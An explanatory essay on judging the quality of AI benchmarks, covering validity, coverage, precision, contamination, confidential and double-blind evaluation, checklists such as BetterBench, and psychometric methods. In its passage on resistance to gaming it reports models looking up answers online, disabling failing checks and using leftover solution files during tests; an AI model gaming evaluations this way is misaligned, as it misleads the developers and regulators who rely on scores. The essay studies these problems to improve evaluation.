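# Assessing the quality of AI benchmarks, and certifying benchmarks that stay confidential

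## What makes a benchmark good, and why would anyone need to certify one?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, used to measure and compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems, or dangerous requests that a model should refuse. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s. After years of largely unfulfilled promises from AI researchers, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began to set concrete problems with shared data and test the resulting programs on unseen examples.

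Benchmark scores now inform much more important decisions than they once did. Developers and regulators use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025), and firms use them to decide which tasks to automate. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model as posing systemic risk, which brings heavier obligations. Evaluation methods have not kept up with these uses. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance in January 2026, it described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

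### From an item to a claim

A benchmark consists of items. An item is one question or task with its answer key or grading rule. The evaluator sends the question to the model, the model returns a response, and a scorer decides whether the response counts as correct or, in a safety test, as harmful. The scorer may be a program that compares a letter with the key, a human expert, or a second language model that applies a rubric, meaning a written list of what a response must contain to earn each mark. If the scorer gives item *i* a mark *sᵢ* of 1 or 0, the headline number for *n* items is simply the average:

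score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₙ*) / *n*

A benchmark score is simple to calculate, but it depends on consequential choices, such as the answer format. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether models can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory protocol. OpenAI ran an early version in 2025 with one correct option to pick per question, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct option. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier format had reached its ceiling. A reader who saw only the 59% scores would have concluded that the newer model, o3, knew no more about virology than o1.

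Someone then has to turn the number into a statement about the model. Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of a system that correctly answers 15 of 20 questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Calling the system proficient at competition algebra is an interpretation of that measurement, and saying that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a much larger claim. An evaluator could directly measure accuracy on the exercises in a linear algebra textbook. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an ability that people can observe only through tasks that stand in for it, and the 15 correct answers support a claim about the textbook exercises far better than a claim about this construct.

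Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the inference from a benchmark score to a decision into steps. One step generalizes from the test items to new items of the same kind, which requires that the model has not trained on the test, that the items are a fair sample, and that there are enough of them. Further steps generalize to other benchmarks for the same task, and to the task itself as people ordinarily understand it. A decision requires another step, with conditions about costs, benefits, fairness and side effects that no test item measures. Borrowing an analogy from educational testing, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can undermine the whole inference even if the others are sound.

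Real release decisions involve all of these steps. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company acknowledged some uncertainty and released the related Claude Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion based on the public evidence. It also noted that the judgement relied heavily on what may have been fewer than ten human experts, and that one automated design task may have given the model too little computing power to show its full ability. The decision therefore depended on much besides scores.

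### Five qualities

*What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines a high-quality benchmark as one that is interpretable, usable, and clear about its purpose and scope. These qualities are valuable, but a benchmark could have all of them and still contain wrong answers. Five more specific qualities also matter here.

The most basic is construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the named construct. It depends more on how the score is interpreted than on the test itself, as the Olympiad example suggests, so a respectable benchmark can still mislead. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) gives the example of GPQA, a well-regarded set of science questions whose results are often used to support inflated claims about reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that a little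 under half of the 445 benchmarks in one review came with no evidence of validity.

Coverage is how much of the subject, or of the list of risks, a benchmark's items sample. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park could give each candidate the same mark two days in a row without showing whether they can drive on a motorway. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce its scores while systematically under-covering what it is meant to measure.

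Questions must also be unambiguous, the answer key must be right, and the scorer must recognise correct answers. Fixing one fault can introduce another, as happened with ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. Each photograph had a single label, though Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth had several plausible ones. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. Under that rule, a program shown a miniature schnauzer could guess "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and get full marks. A program that guessed two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get nothing, even if the picture showed a dog in a street.

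A benchmark is precise if its scores vary little by chance. Suppose a model would succeed on a proportion *p* of all items of a certain kind, and a benchmark samples *n* of them independently. Its score will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error, and roughly 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of *p*. That margin is about 19 percentage points either way for 15 correct answers out of 20, and about 4 points for 300 out of 400. The formula assumes that items are independent, so it understates the error when many items are rewordings of one question, because twenty rewordings provide little more information than one.

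Resistance to gaming is the hardest quality to secure, because both models and companies can undermine it. A model's score can rise with no matching gain in ability when its training data contains test items or close variants of them, a problem called contamination. Models also find shortcuts during the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists looking up answers online, disabling the checks that a program is failing, and finding solution files left in the test environment. Companies can also choose which results to show. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which one leading developer was found to have tried 27 private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users'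 votes, and published the best scorer.

### Who hides what from whom

Keeping the questions secret is an obvious defence against contamination, but it is difficult when testing somebody else's model. A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. Most leading developers keep their weights private and offer access through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send text to the model on the developer's computers and receive its replies. An evaluator who tests through an API therefore gives the developer every question in readable form.

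*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the result to an exam whose candidate may have seen the questions in advance. The developer can promise by contract not to record the questions, but Trask and colleagues argue that they could still leak into later training by accident, and the evaluator has to take the promise on trust. This problem doesn't arise when a model's weights are public, because the evaluator can download them and run the test in private. Developers of proprietary models have strong reasons not to share their weights, which took an enormous investment to produce and could be put to dangerous use if stolen. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. They propose double-blind evaluation, which runs the test inside sealed hardware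 so that the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights.

The other confidentiality problem concerns developers' internal evaluations, which are tests that they run on their own models and do not publish in full. Developers have some good reasons for this, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could teach dangerous information to someone who would misuse it, and published items soon end up in training data. But secrecy also makes the tests hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons, which it described as covering general knowledge of them and specific steps towards making one. Reed and colleagues could not tell from this description whether the questions required recalling facts or reasoning and planning, or how detailed an answer had to be. *LLM Olympiad* (2026)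 argues more generally that closed benchmarks delay direct training on the test, but prevent the wider research community from auditing them and leave developers with an incentive to experiment privately and disclose the flattering results.

Secret benchmarks run by independent evaluators and internal evaluations run by AI companies need different safeguards. An independent evaluator knows what is in its benchmark and mainly needs to prevent leaks. In an internal evaluation, the company that wants to release the model also wrote the questions, chose the scorer and reported the result. Better encryption would not help an outsider judge whether those questions were any good. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety details should stay confidential, and argue that this is why independent experts should examine them, as accountants examine company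 books that investors never see.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a company has built a secret suite of 400 items to test whether its new model would assist biological misuse. It announces, "The model gave harmful help on 8 of 400 items, or 2%, so it is safe to release." An examiner would have to separate three claims in this announcement: that the company computed the score as stated, that the suite is a good test of biological misuse, and that the decision to release follows from the score.

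Outsiders can check the computation without reading the questions, and the simplest tool for this is hashing. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. If the company publishes the fingerprint of its 400 items before the test, anyone who later fingerprints the file it used can tell whether it swapped in easier questions. Further safeguards can establish which model and which scorer ran. If the company uses them all and everything checks out, outsiders know that the items were the promised ones, the right model answered them, and the scorer counted 8 harmful responses.

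About 300 of the items in the file are blunt, one-sentence requests that name a weapon, which almost any model with safety training refuses. The remaining 100 ask for facts from an undergraduate textbook, so answering them does little harm. No item asks for help with a laboratory procedure that has failed, and none spreads a dangerous request over several innocent-looking questions. The scorer, a second language model, marks any response that opens with a warning as harmless, regardless of what follows. The company has therefore measured how well its model refuses crude requests, using a faulty scorer. The file matches the published fingerprint, but that match is no evidence that the test is good.

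Nobody outside the company can discover this from the announcement, the fingerprint or the 2% figure. Someone has to read the items, test the scorer against expert judgement and compare the suite with a list of ways misuse could happen. For buyers and regulators who aren't allowed to do this themselves, an auditor could sign a quality certificate stating that the suite meets stated criteria and what the limits of that statement are. An auditor who only verified the company's claims would have to pass this suite. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should both verify what a company says and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

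The third claim can fail even with a better test. Suppose specialists rewrite the suite until its coverage is broad and its scorer reliable, and the model again gives harmful help on 8 of 400 items. The average counts those eight responses equally, although one might contain the step that a would-be attacker lacked. The 2% is also a rate per request, and a determined person makes many requests. If each request had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one harmful response in fifty requests would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. One person's attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be well above or below that, and the company would need further evidence to say which. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues more generally that even a well-supported finding about a model's capability does not by itself justify extending a benchmark result to practice.

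A company could make its reasoning easier to test by stating beforehand which result would change its mind. Reed and colleagues checked three of the more detailed safety reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none stated such a result. The invented company didn't either. It released its model at 2%, and readers can't tell from its announcement whether it would also have released it at 10%.

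## What do quality checklists find when they are applied to benchmarks?

The invented company might have caught several of its mistakes by working through a list of good practices before it ran the test. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to score existing AI benchmarks against such a list. Its 46 criteria follow the stages of a benchmark's life. They draw on benchmarking in other fields, such as transistor hardware and bioinformatics, and on interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers.

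Developers first design the benchmark by choosing what to test and how. They then collect the items and write the scoring code, document both, and keep everything working after release. Eventually they retire the benchmark, because models can score no higher on it or a better test exists. Reuel and colleagues set no criteria for retirement, since they were scoring benchmarks still in use. The table gives sample criteria for the other stages, with average scores across 24 benchmarks.

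| Stage | Sample criteria | Average score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers define the ability they test; they involve experts in the subject; they state how well humans and random guessing would do | 10.8 |
| Implementation | The evaluation code is available; a script reproduces the published results; developers report statistical uncertainty | 6.2 |
| Documentation | Developers explain how they collected the data; they state the benchmark's limitations; they specify a licence | 10.1 |
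| Maintenance | Someone has checked the code within the past year; users have a channel for feedback; developers name a contact person | 9.6 |

At least two of the authors independently read each benchmark's website, paper and code, then agreed on a score for every criterion. A benchmark earned 15 points for meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its developers mentioned the matter but did nothing about it, and 0 if they ignored it. Criteria that did not apply dropped out of the average. The authors regarded an average of 10 as reasonably good. They also merged implementation, documentation and maintenance into one usability score:

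usability = (*n*₁*s*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂ + *n*₃*s*₃) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

Here *s* is a stage's average score and *n* is the number of criteria that apply. This weighting makes every criterion in the three stages count equally, so naming a contact person adds as much to the score as reporting the uncertainty of the results.

Published figures for the study differ. The abstract on the conference's web page for *BetterBench* gives 40 practices and 25 benchmarks. The full text in the conference archive gives 46 and 24, as do the version posted in November 2024, the authors' policy brief for Stanford HAI and the BetterBench home page. The second set is therefore the one to use, and an appendix names all 24 benchmarks. The 40 may come from the authors' blank checklist for benchmark developers, which has 40 entries.

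### Popular benchmarks with poor marks

Implementation was the weakest stage. The 16 benchmarks that test foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, scored especially low, averaging 5.5. Of all 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and four more had scripts for only some of the results. For 14, the developers had neither tested a model more than once nor reported any statistical significance or uncertainty. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model's score can change between runs, and a small lead over another model may be due to chance.

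MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, received the lowest score, a weighted average of 5.5. GPQA, the set of science questions from the previous section, scored 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini all reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. Reuel and colleagues also found both benchmarks in Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software, and worried that regulators would have the same problem. However, their raters worked from websites, papers and code, so MMLU's low score doesn't measure how many of its answers are wrong.

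BetterBench's public repository rates benchmarks from one to three stars, with separate scores for design and usability and an explanation for each criterion. Anyone can suggest another benchmark, and developers who disagree with their ratings can request a reassessment. The project's home page still describes the original 24 benchmarks.

### Collecting the evidence automatically

Two people reading every paper and code repository cannot keep up with hundreds of new benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) also points out that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. Its software instead gathers existing records: a community database of test results, language-model summaries of benchmark documentation, and catalogues of model details. The software links each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored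 0.994 on "MATH" to a specific version, MATH-500, in the results of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The software then computes four signals. Reproducibility shows whether a record includes the settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum response length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Completeness is the share of 28 descriptive fields that are filled in. Provenance shows whether the model's developer or an outsider reported the result, along with the benchmark's known risks. For comparability, the software compares reports of the same model on the same test, flags gaps above 5%, and lists any differences in set-up.

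Reuel, Chim and colleagues applied this to 635 benchmarks, 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' records contained none. The median completeness of benchmark documentation was 10.7%, or three of 28 fields.

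That last figure needs careful interpretation because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation record in the source the software draws on. A benchmark could therefore score badly because nobody had yet catalogued its paper. Two of the 28 fields, including one for a link to a plan registered before the test, were empty for every benchmark. The paper describes completeness as a measure of adequacy, not rigour.

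The lack of outside checks is harder to explain away. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, which leaves very little to compare. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 showed a gap above the 5% threshold. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold is the same for every benchmark, regardless of size. On a test of 30 questions, two answers that change on a second run can move the score by 6.7 points. Even so, a reader who saw only one report would not know that another differed.

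### Official guidance for evaluators

Government bodies have written advice for people who choose and run benchmarks, but it does not include a scoring system. NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, groups voluntary practices under three headings: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The agency accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and it asked commenters which of its practices were established and which were still emerging. Princeton researchers commented that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" as an objective, and urged the agency to treat reliability as a separate one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments in November on a further draft about uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do.

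In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on AI 800-2 with guidance for outside evaluators who choose among existing benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance of this kind. It involves closer examination of test items than BetterBench does, and advises evaluators to read the items themselves where they can. It also advises them to record what each benchmark is claimed to measure and how well the evidence supports that claim. They should decide whether the benchmark measures the ability directly, measures something related, or predicts a later outcome, because each needs different evidence. A benchmark that is too easy or too hard cannot separate models, and one with too few items cannot detect a difference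 that matters.

The network advises evaluators who use software to mark responses to compare the software's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Experts who did this would soon have noticed the invented company's worst fault, which was that its scorer passed any response that opened with a warning. The network adds that automation can distort a benchmark before anyone writes an item, since designers tend to test abilities that a machine can easily score. But the network's guidance excludes tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so it does not cover the company's suite of 400 dangerous requests.

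Most questions specific to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, also fall outside it. The network refers evaluators with those questions to a 2025 checklist by Zhu and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. This checklist concentrates on whether completing a task requires the skill under test, and whether the scorer can detect success. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. A rater who checked only for code and documentation could easily have missed this flaw.

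### Scoring a benchmark by formula

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, assess benchmarks by calculation instead of using raters. They ran 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks and calculated three measures of quality from which items each model got right. This method doesn't require reading the items.

Ranking consistency is how closely a benchmark's ranking of models matches those of other benchmarks in its field. Kendall's τ compares two benchmarks. It is the number of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A benchmark's consistency is its average τ with the other benchmarks.

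Discriminability is meant to capture how well a benchmark separates models:

discriminability = (*σ* / *m*) × √*q*

In this formula *σ* is the standard deviation of the models' scores, *m* is their mean, and *q* is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than two percentage points.

The remaining measure, capability alignment, is used to find suspicious items. Qian and colleagues assume that the larger model within a family is the more capable. An inversion occurs when the larger model fails an item that a smaller one gets right, which might indicate a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. If *r* is the proportion of comparisons that produce inversions, the alignment score is *e*^(−12*r*). SIQA, a test of social reasoning, scored only 0.23, which corresponds to inversions in about 12% of comparisons.

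SIQA had the lowest combined score on the three measures, 0.40. AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition for American school students, had the highest, 0.79, although it agreed least with comparable benchmarks. Its score is high partly because the formulas favour hard tests. Scores on MATH-500 ran from 49% to 87%, which gave it a discriminability of 0.16. Scores on IFBench, a test of following instructions, ran only from 11% to 32%, but its discriminability was 0.31 because the formula divides by the mean score, which was lower. Very hard items also produce few inversions, since small models hardly ever get them right.

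The assumptions behind the other measures can fail too. Benchmarks that share a fault will agree with one another, and a good test of a neglected ability may not agree with any other benchmark. If a weakness grows with model size, a test that correctly detects it will appear to have many defective items.

The invented suite shows how ambiguous a low discriminability score can be. If several rival models also gave harmful help on about 2% of the requests, no two of them would differ by more than two points, so *q* and the suite's discriminability would both be zero. An outsider could get this useful warning without seeing any of the dangerous questions, but couldn't tell from the score whether the requests were too crude to test the models or the models were all safe.

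Qian and colleagues also tested whether they could use their measures to select the most useful items. When they kept only 35% of the items, models ranked in nearly the same order as on the full benchmarks, with an average τ of 0.93. Three models not used in the calculations moved by one place on average. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a test that is cheaper to run. It is weaker evidence that the selected items are better, because the method favours items on which larger models beat smaller ones, and the check was whether the models kept their order. The scores changed a great deal, though, with the largest Qwen3 model's average rising from 69% on the full benchmarks to 92% on the shortened ones.

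### Do the ratings deserve trust?

A rating is a measurement, so it needs the same scrutiny as a benchmark score, and it should depend little on who does the rating. BetterBench began by having three of its authors score the same benchmark, and they rewrote their guidelines wherever they had read a criterion differently. The published marks are those the raters later agreed on, so readers cannot tell from them how often two raters initially disagreed. All the raters had also helped to write the criteria.

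Reuel, Chim and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers, but on another task. Two reviewers sorted 730 recommendations from 52 papers into categories. For most labels, their agreement was between 0.87 and 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deciding whether a benchmark "partially" addresses its limitations leaves more room for opinion. Outsiders could test agreement on the BetterBench marks with fairly little effort by applying its guidelines to the same 24 benchmarks without seeing the published marks.

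A useful rating should also predict something, such as how many errors a benchmark contains. Specialists could test this by rechecking a random sample of items from each of the 24 benchmarks. With so few benchmarks, the correlation between ratings and errors would have to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Reuel and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they found that benchmarks with better design scores tended to have better usability scores, with a correlation of 0.69. That might only mean that careful teams write both good documentation and clear statements of purpose. Testing whether highly rated benchmarks better predict real performance would be harder still, because it requires records of how the models performed in actual use.

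The ratings exclude construct validity because judging it was thought to require experts in each benchmark's field. They also exclude resistance to gaming, which was considered too dependent on context or too hard for outsiders to verify. The score therefore largely omits two of the five qualities from the previous section, so GPQA can earn a respectable 11.0 even though people base inflated claims about reasoning on it. A separate review of 445 benchmarks examined construct validity.

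A benchmark can also meet most of the checklist and still be poor. Suppose the invented company defines its construct, consults a biologist, cites the literature and meets every other design criterion, but never validates its scorer. It loses all 15 points on one of 14 criteria and still averages 13.9 for design, far above the threshold of 10. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers could game the assessment by picking the easy criteria, for example by updating the date of the last code check without checking the code, and they ask developers not to. They also warn that the ratings offer only minimum assurance and can't show whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

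They reply that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. A stronger defence is that documentation makes other checks possible, and they do point out that missing scripts make results harder to reproduce and scrutinise. An outsider without the script cannot easily find out whether the published score was a fluke. If two laboratories don't report the temperature and response limit, nobody can tell whether they disagree about a model or merely tested it differently. Reuel, Chim and colleagues make a similar case for collecting records in one place, since someone who reads only one source cannot see where it disagrees with others. They assign no grades or pass marks, which suits this kind of evidence, because a high completeness score does not mean that anyone has used the documentation to look for faults.

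This defence works best for public benchmarks, the only kind BetterBench was designed for. A secret suite would lose points because outsiders cannot obtain its data, although the network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. Its developer could still write all the documentation and give it to an auditor in confidence. For the invented company, that documentation would have to include the 400 items and a sample of the scorer's verdicts, because they contain the suite's most serious faults, which a checklist would barely examine.

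## How can one tell whether a benchmark measures what its name says?

BetterBench's ratings leave out construct validity, but psychologists have long studied how to judge it. Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so a psychologist who writes a test for either has nothing definitive to check it against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained what could count as evidence instead, and researchers who study AI benchmarks still build on it.

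"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. A psychologist who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because ambitious students might sweat too. The claim becomes more plausible if high scorers also strike their friends as tense, and if patients with anxiety disorders score higher than other people. If the scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, the test probably doesn't measure ambition. Similarly, the claim that a model is a good software engineer needs more evidence than its score on programming exercises.

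Cronbach and Meehl describe several kinds of evidence, most of which have a natural equivalent for AI models.

| Kind of evidence | Example from psychology | Possible equivalent for a coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between groups | Churchgoers and non-churchgoers score differently on a scale of attitudes to the church | Models with a lot of code in their training data outscore similar models with little |
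| Correlations with other tests | Two tests of anxiety give similar results | Two coding benchmarks rank models in a similar order |
| Internal structure | Answers about different kinds of dominant behaviour correlate with one another | Models that can fix one kind of bug tend to fix others |
| Change after an intervention | Teaching that improves pupils' schoolwork also raises their test scores | Training that makes a model more useful to programmers also raises its score |
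| The process behind the answers | Pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions | A model writes correct code but loses the mark for its formatting |

A test is also a poor measure of intellectual ability if coaching raises pupils' scores without improving their schoolwork. A model trained on a benchmark's own questions is much like a coached pupil, because its score may rise without a matching improvement in its ability.

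This evidence can set limits on a test's validity, though it doesn't produce a single validity score. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic, which has nothing to do with creativity as the tester defines it. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variation.

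All of this depends on agreement about what the construct is. Someone who takes aggressiveness to mean physical assault will not accept evidence that includes suppressed anger. Cronbach and Meehl therefore asked test designers to set out how they expected a construct to relate to other constructs and to observable behaviour. They called these relationships a nomological network. They also regarded a claim of validity as unsubstantiated unless the evidence was public and other scientists could criticise it. The developer of a secret benchmark cannot fully meet that standard, but it could publish how the benchmark's scores correlate with scores on other tests without revealing any questions.

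### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how much evidence of this kind benchmark developers provide. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, removed off-topic papers, leaving 522. The team's 29 expert reviewers then checked these and kept 445.

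For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the phenomenon (the team's word for a construct), the task used to measure it, the metric that scores the task, and the claims the developers base on the scores. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key.

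Of the 445 papers, about 22% did not define what they set out to measure. Among those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, as often happens with terms such as "harmlessness". That leaves about 41% of all the papers with a widely accepted definition.

Many developers also used convenience sampling, which means choosing items because they were easy to obtain. It was the only sampling method in 12.3% of cases and one of several in another 27.0%. This can distort results in ways that are hard to notice. For example, students sit the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle, and a model's score on them would not predict how well it calculates with less convenient ones. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half offered some evidence of validity, but only 35.2%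 compared their benchmark with other benchmarks of similar phenomena.

Like BetterBench's ratings, these figures depend on what developers publish, and a benchmark with no published evidence might still be valid. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. On the 46 papers that two of them read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, and it could not include tests that they kept private.

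Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, each with a short checklist:

- Define the phenomenon precisely, say what the definition excludes, and measure any components separately.
- Measure nothing else. If the benchmark demands a complicated answer format, for example, test separately whether models can produce it.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
- When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare scores on the old and new versions.
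- Test for contamination, and hold some items back for later use.
- Report the number of items and the uncertainty of every main score.
- Study the mistakes that models make, and check whether they have anything to do with the phenomenon.
- Explain why the tasks and the metric suit the definition, and discuss their limitations.

Bean and colleagues tried the list on GSM8K, which did well on several points because its developers made the scope clear, wrote new questions and repeated their tests. But the developers did not analyse the models' errors, and models later did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but were more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

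In a safety test, an error analysis has to cover the passes as well as the failures. The invented company could study all eight responses that its scorer marked harmful and still miss the fault in the scorer, because the responses it wrongly passed are among the other 392.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Developers can follow most of these recommendations and still give their benchmark the wrong name. Comparing its scores with those of other tests can reveal this. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test should agree with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity).

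Psychologists usually rejected tests that correlated too weakly with others. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that correlations could also be too strong. Their classic example was a test of social intelligence that a psychologist had examined in 1936. Three of its parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising people's mental states. These parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to believe that the test measured a separate social ability.

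For AI benchmarks, researchers often compare how two tests rank the same models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *dₙ*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s places in the two rankings. Suppose one coding test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80.

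Now suppose a researcher runs several coding tests and several reasoning tests on the same 50 models. The coding tests correlate 0.80 with one another on average, and the average correlation between a coding test and a reasoning test is 0.78. The 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that the coding tests measure coding ability in particular. If someone removed the labels, the correlations would be almost no help in sorting the tests into coding and reasoning. With 50 models, chance typically moves a correlation of this size by about 0.05, so the gap of 0.02 may mean nothing. A buyer who went by the coding scores would choose much the same models as one who went by the reasoning scores. If the average correlation between coding and reasoning tests had been 0.40, the labels would have reflected a real difference in what the tests measure.

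Tests can also agree because they share a method. In one early study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and the two sets of ratings correlated 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske concluded that researchers need to measure at least two constructs with at least two methods to tell how much the construct and the method each affect the scores. If all the coding and reasoning tests in the invented example were multiple-choice, skill at multiple-choice questions might explain some of their agreement.

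### 56 benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made these comparisons on a large scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal, based on its developers' description. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and another four whose rankings depended on whether models phrased their answers in a form the scorer could match. For the remaining 48, they compared the rank correlations between benchmarks with the same label with those between benchmarks with different labels.

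Capability benchmarks with the same label generally ranked models similarly, but reasoning tests also ranked them much as knowledge tests did. Of the four capability labels, only summarisation was distinct from the others. By contrast, two safety benchmarks for refusal, for bias or for detecting unsafe content often had a correlation near zero, or even a negative one. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks of the same kind, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative.

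Rankings discard a lot of information, so Desai and colleagues also examined answers to individual items. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability *θ* correctly answers an item of difficulty *b* is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *θ*))

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them in two ways. One gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They measured the quality of the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities improve the AUC a lot, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

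| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| A reasoning test and a knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Any two capability tests with the same label | 0.012 |
| Any two safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
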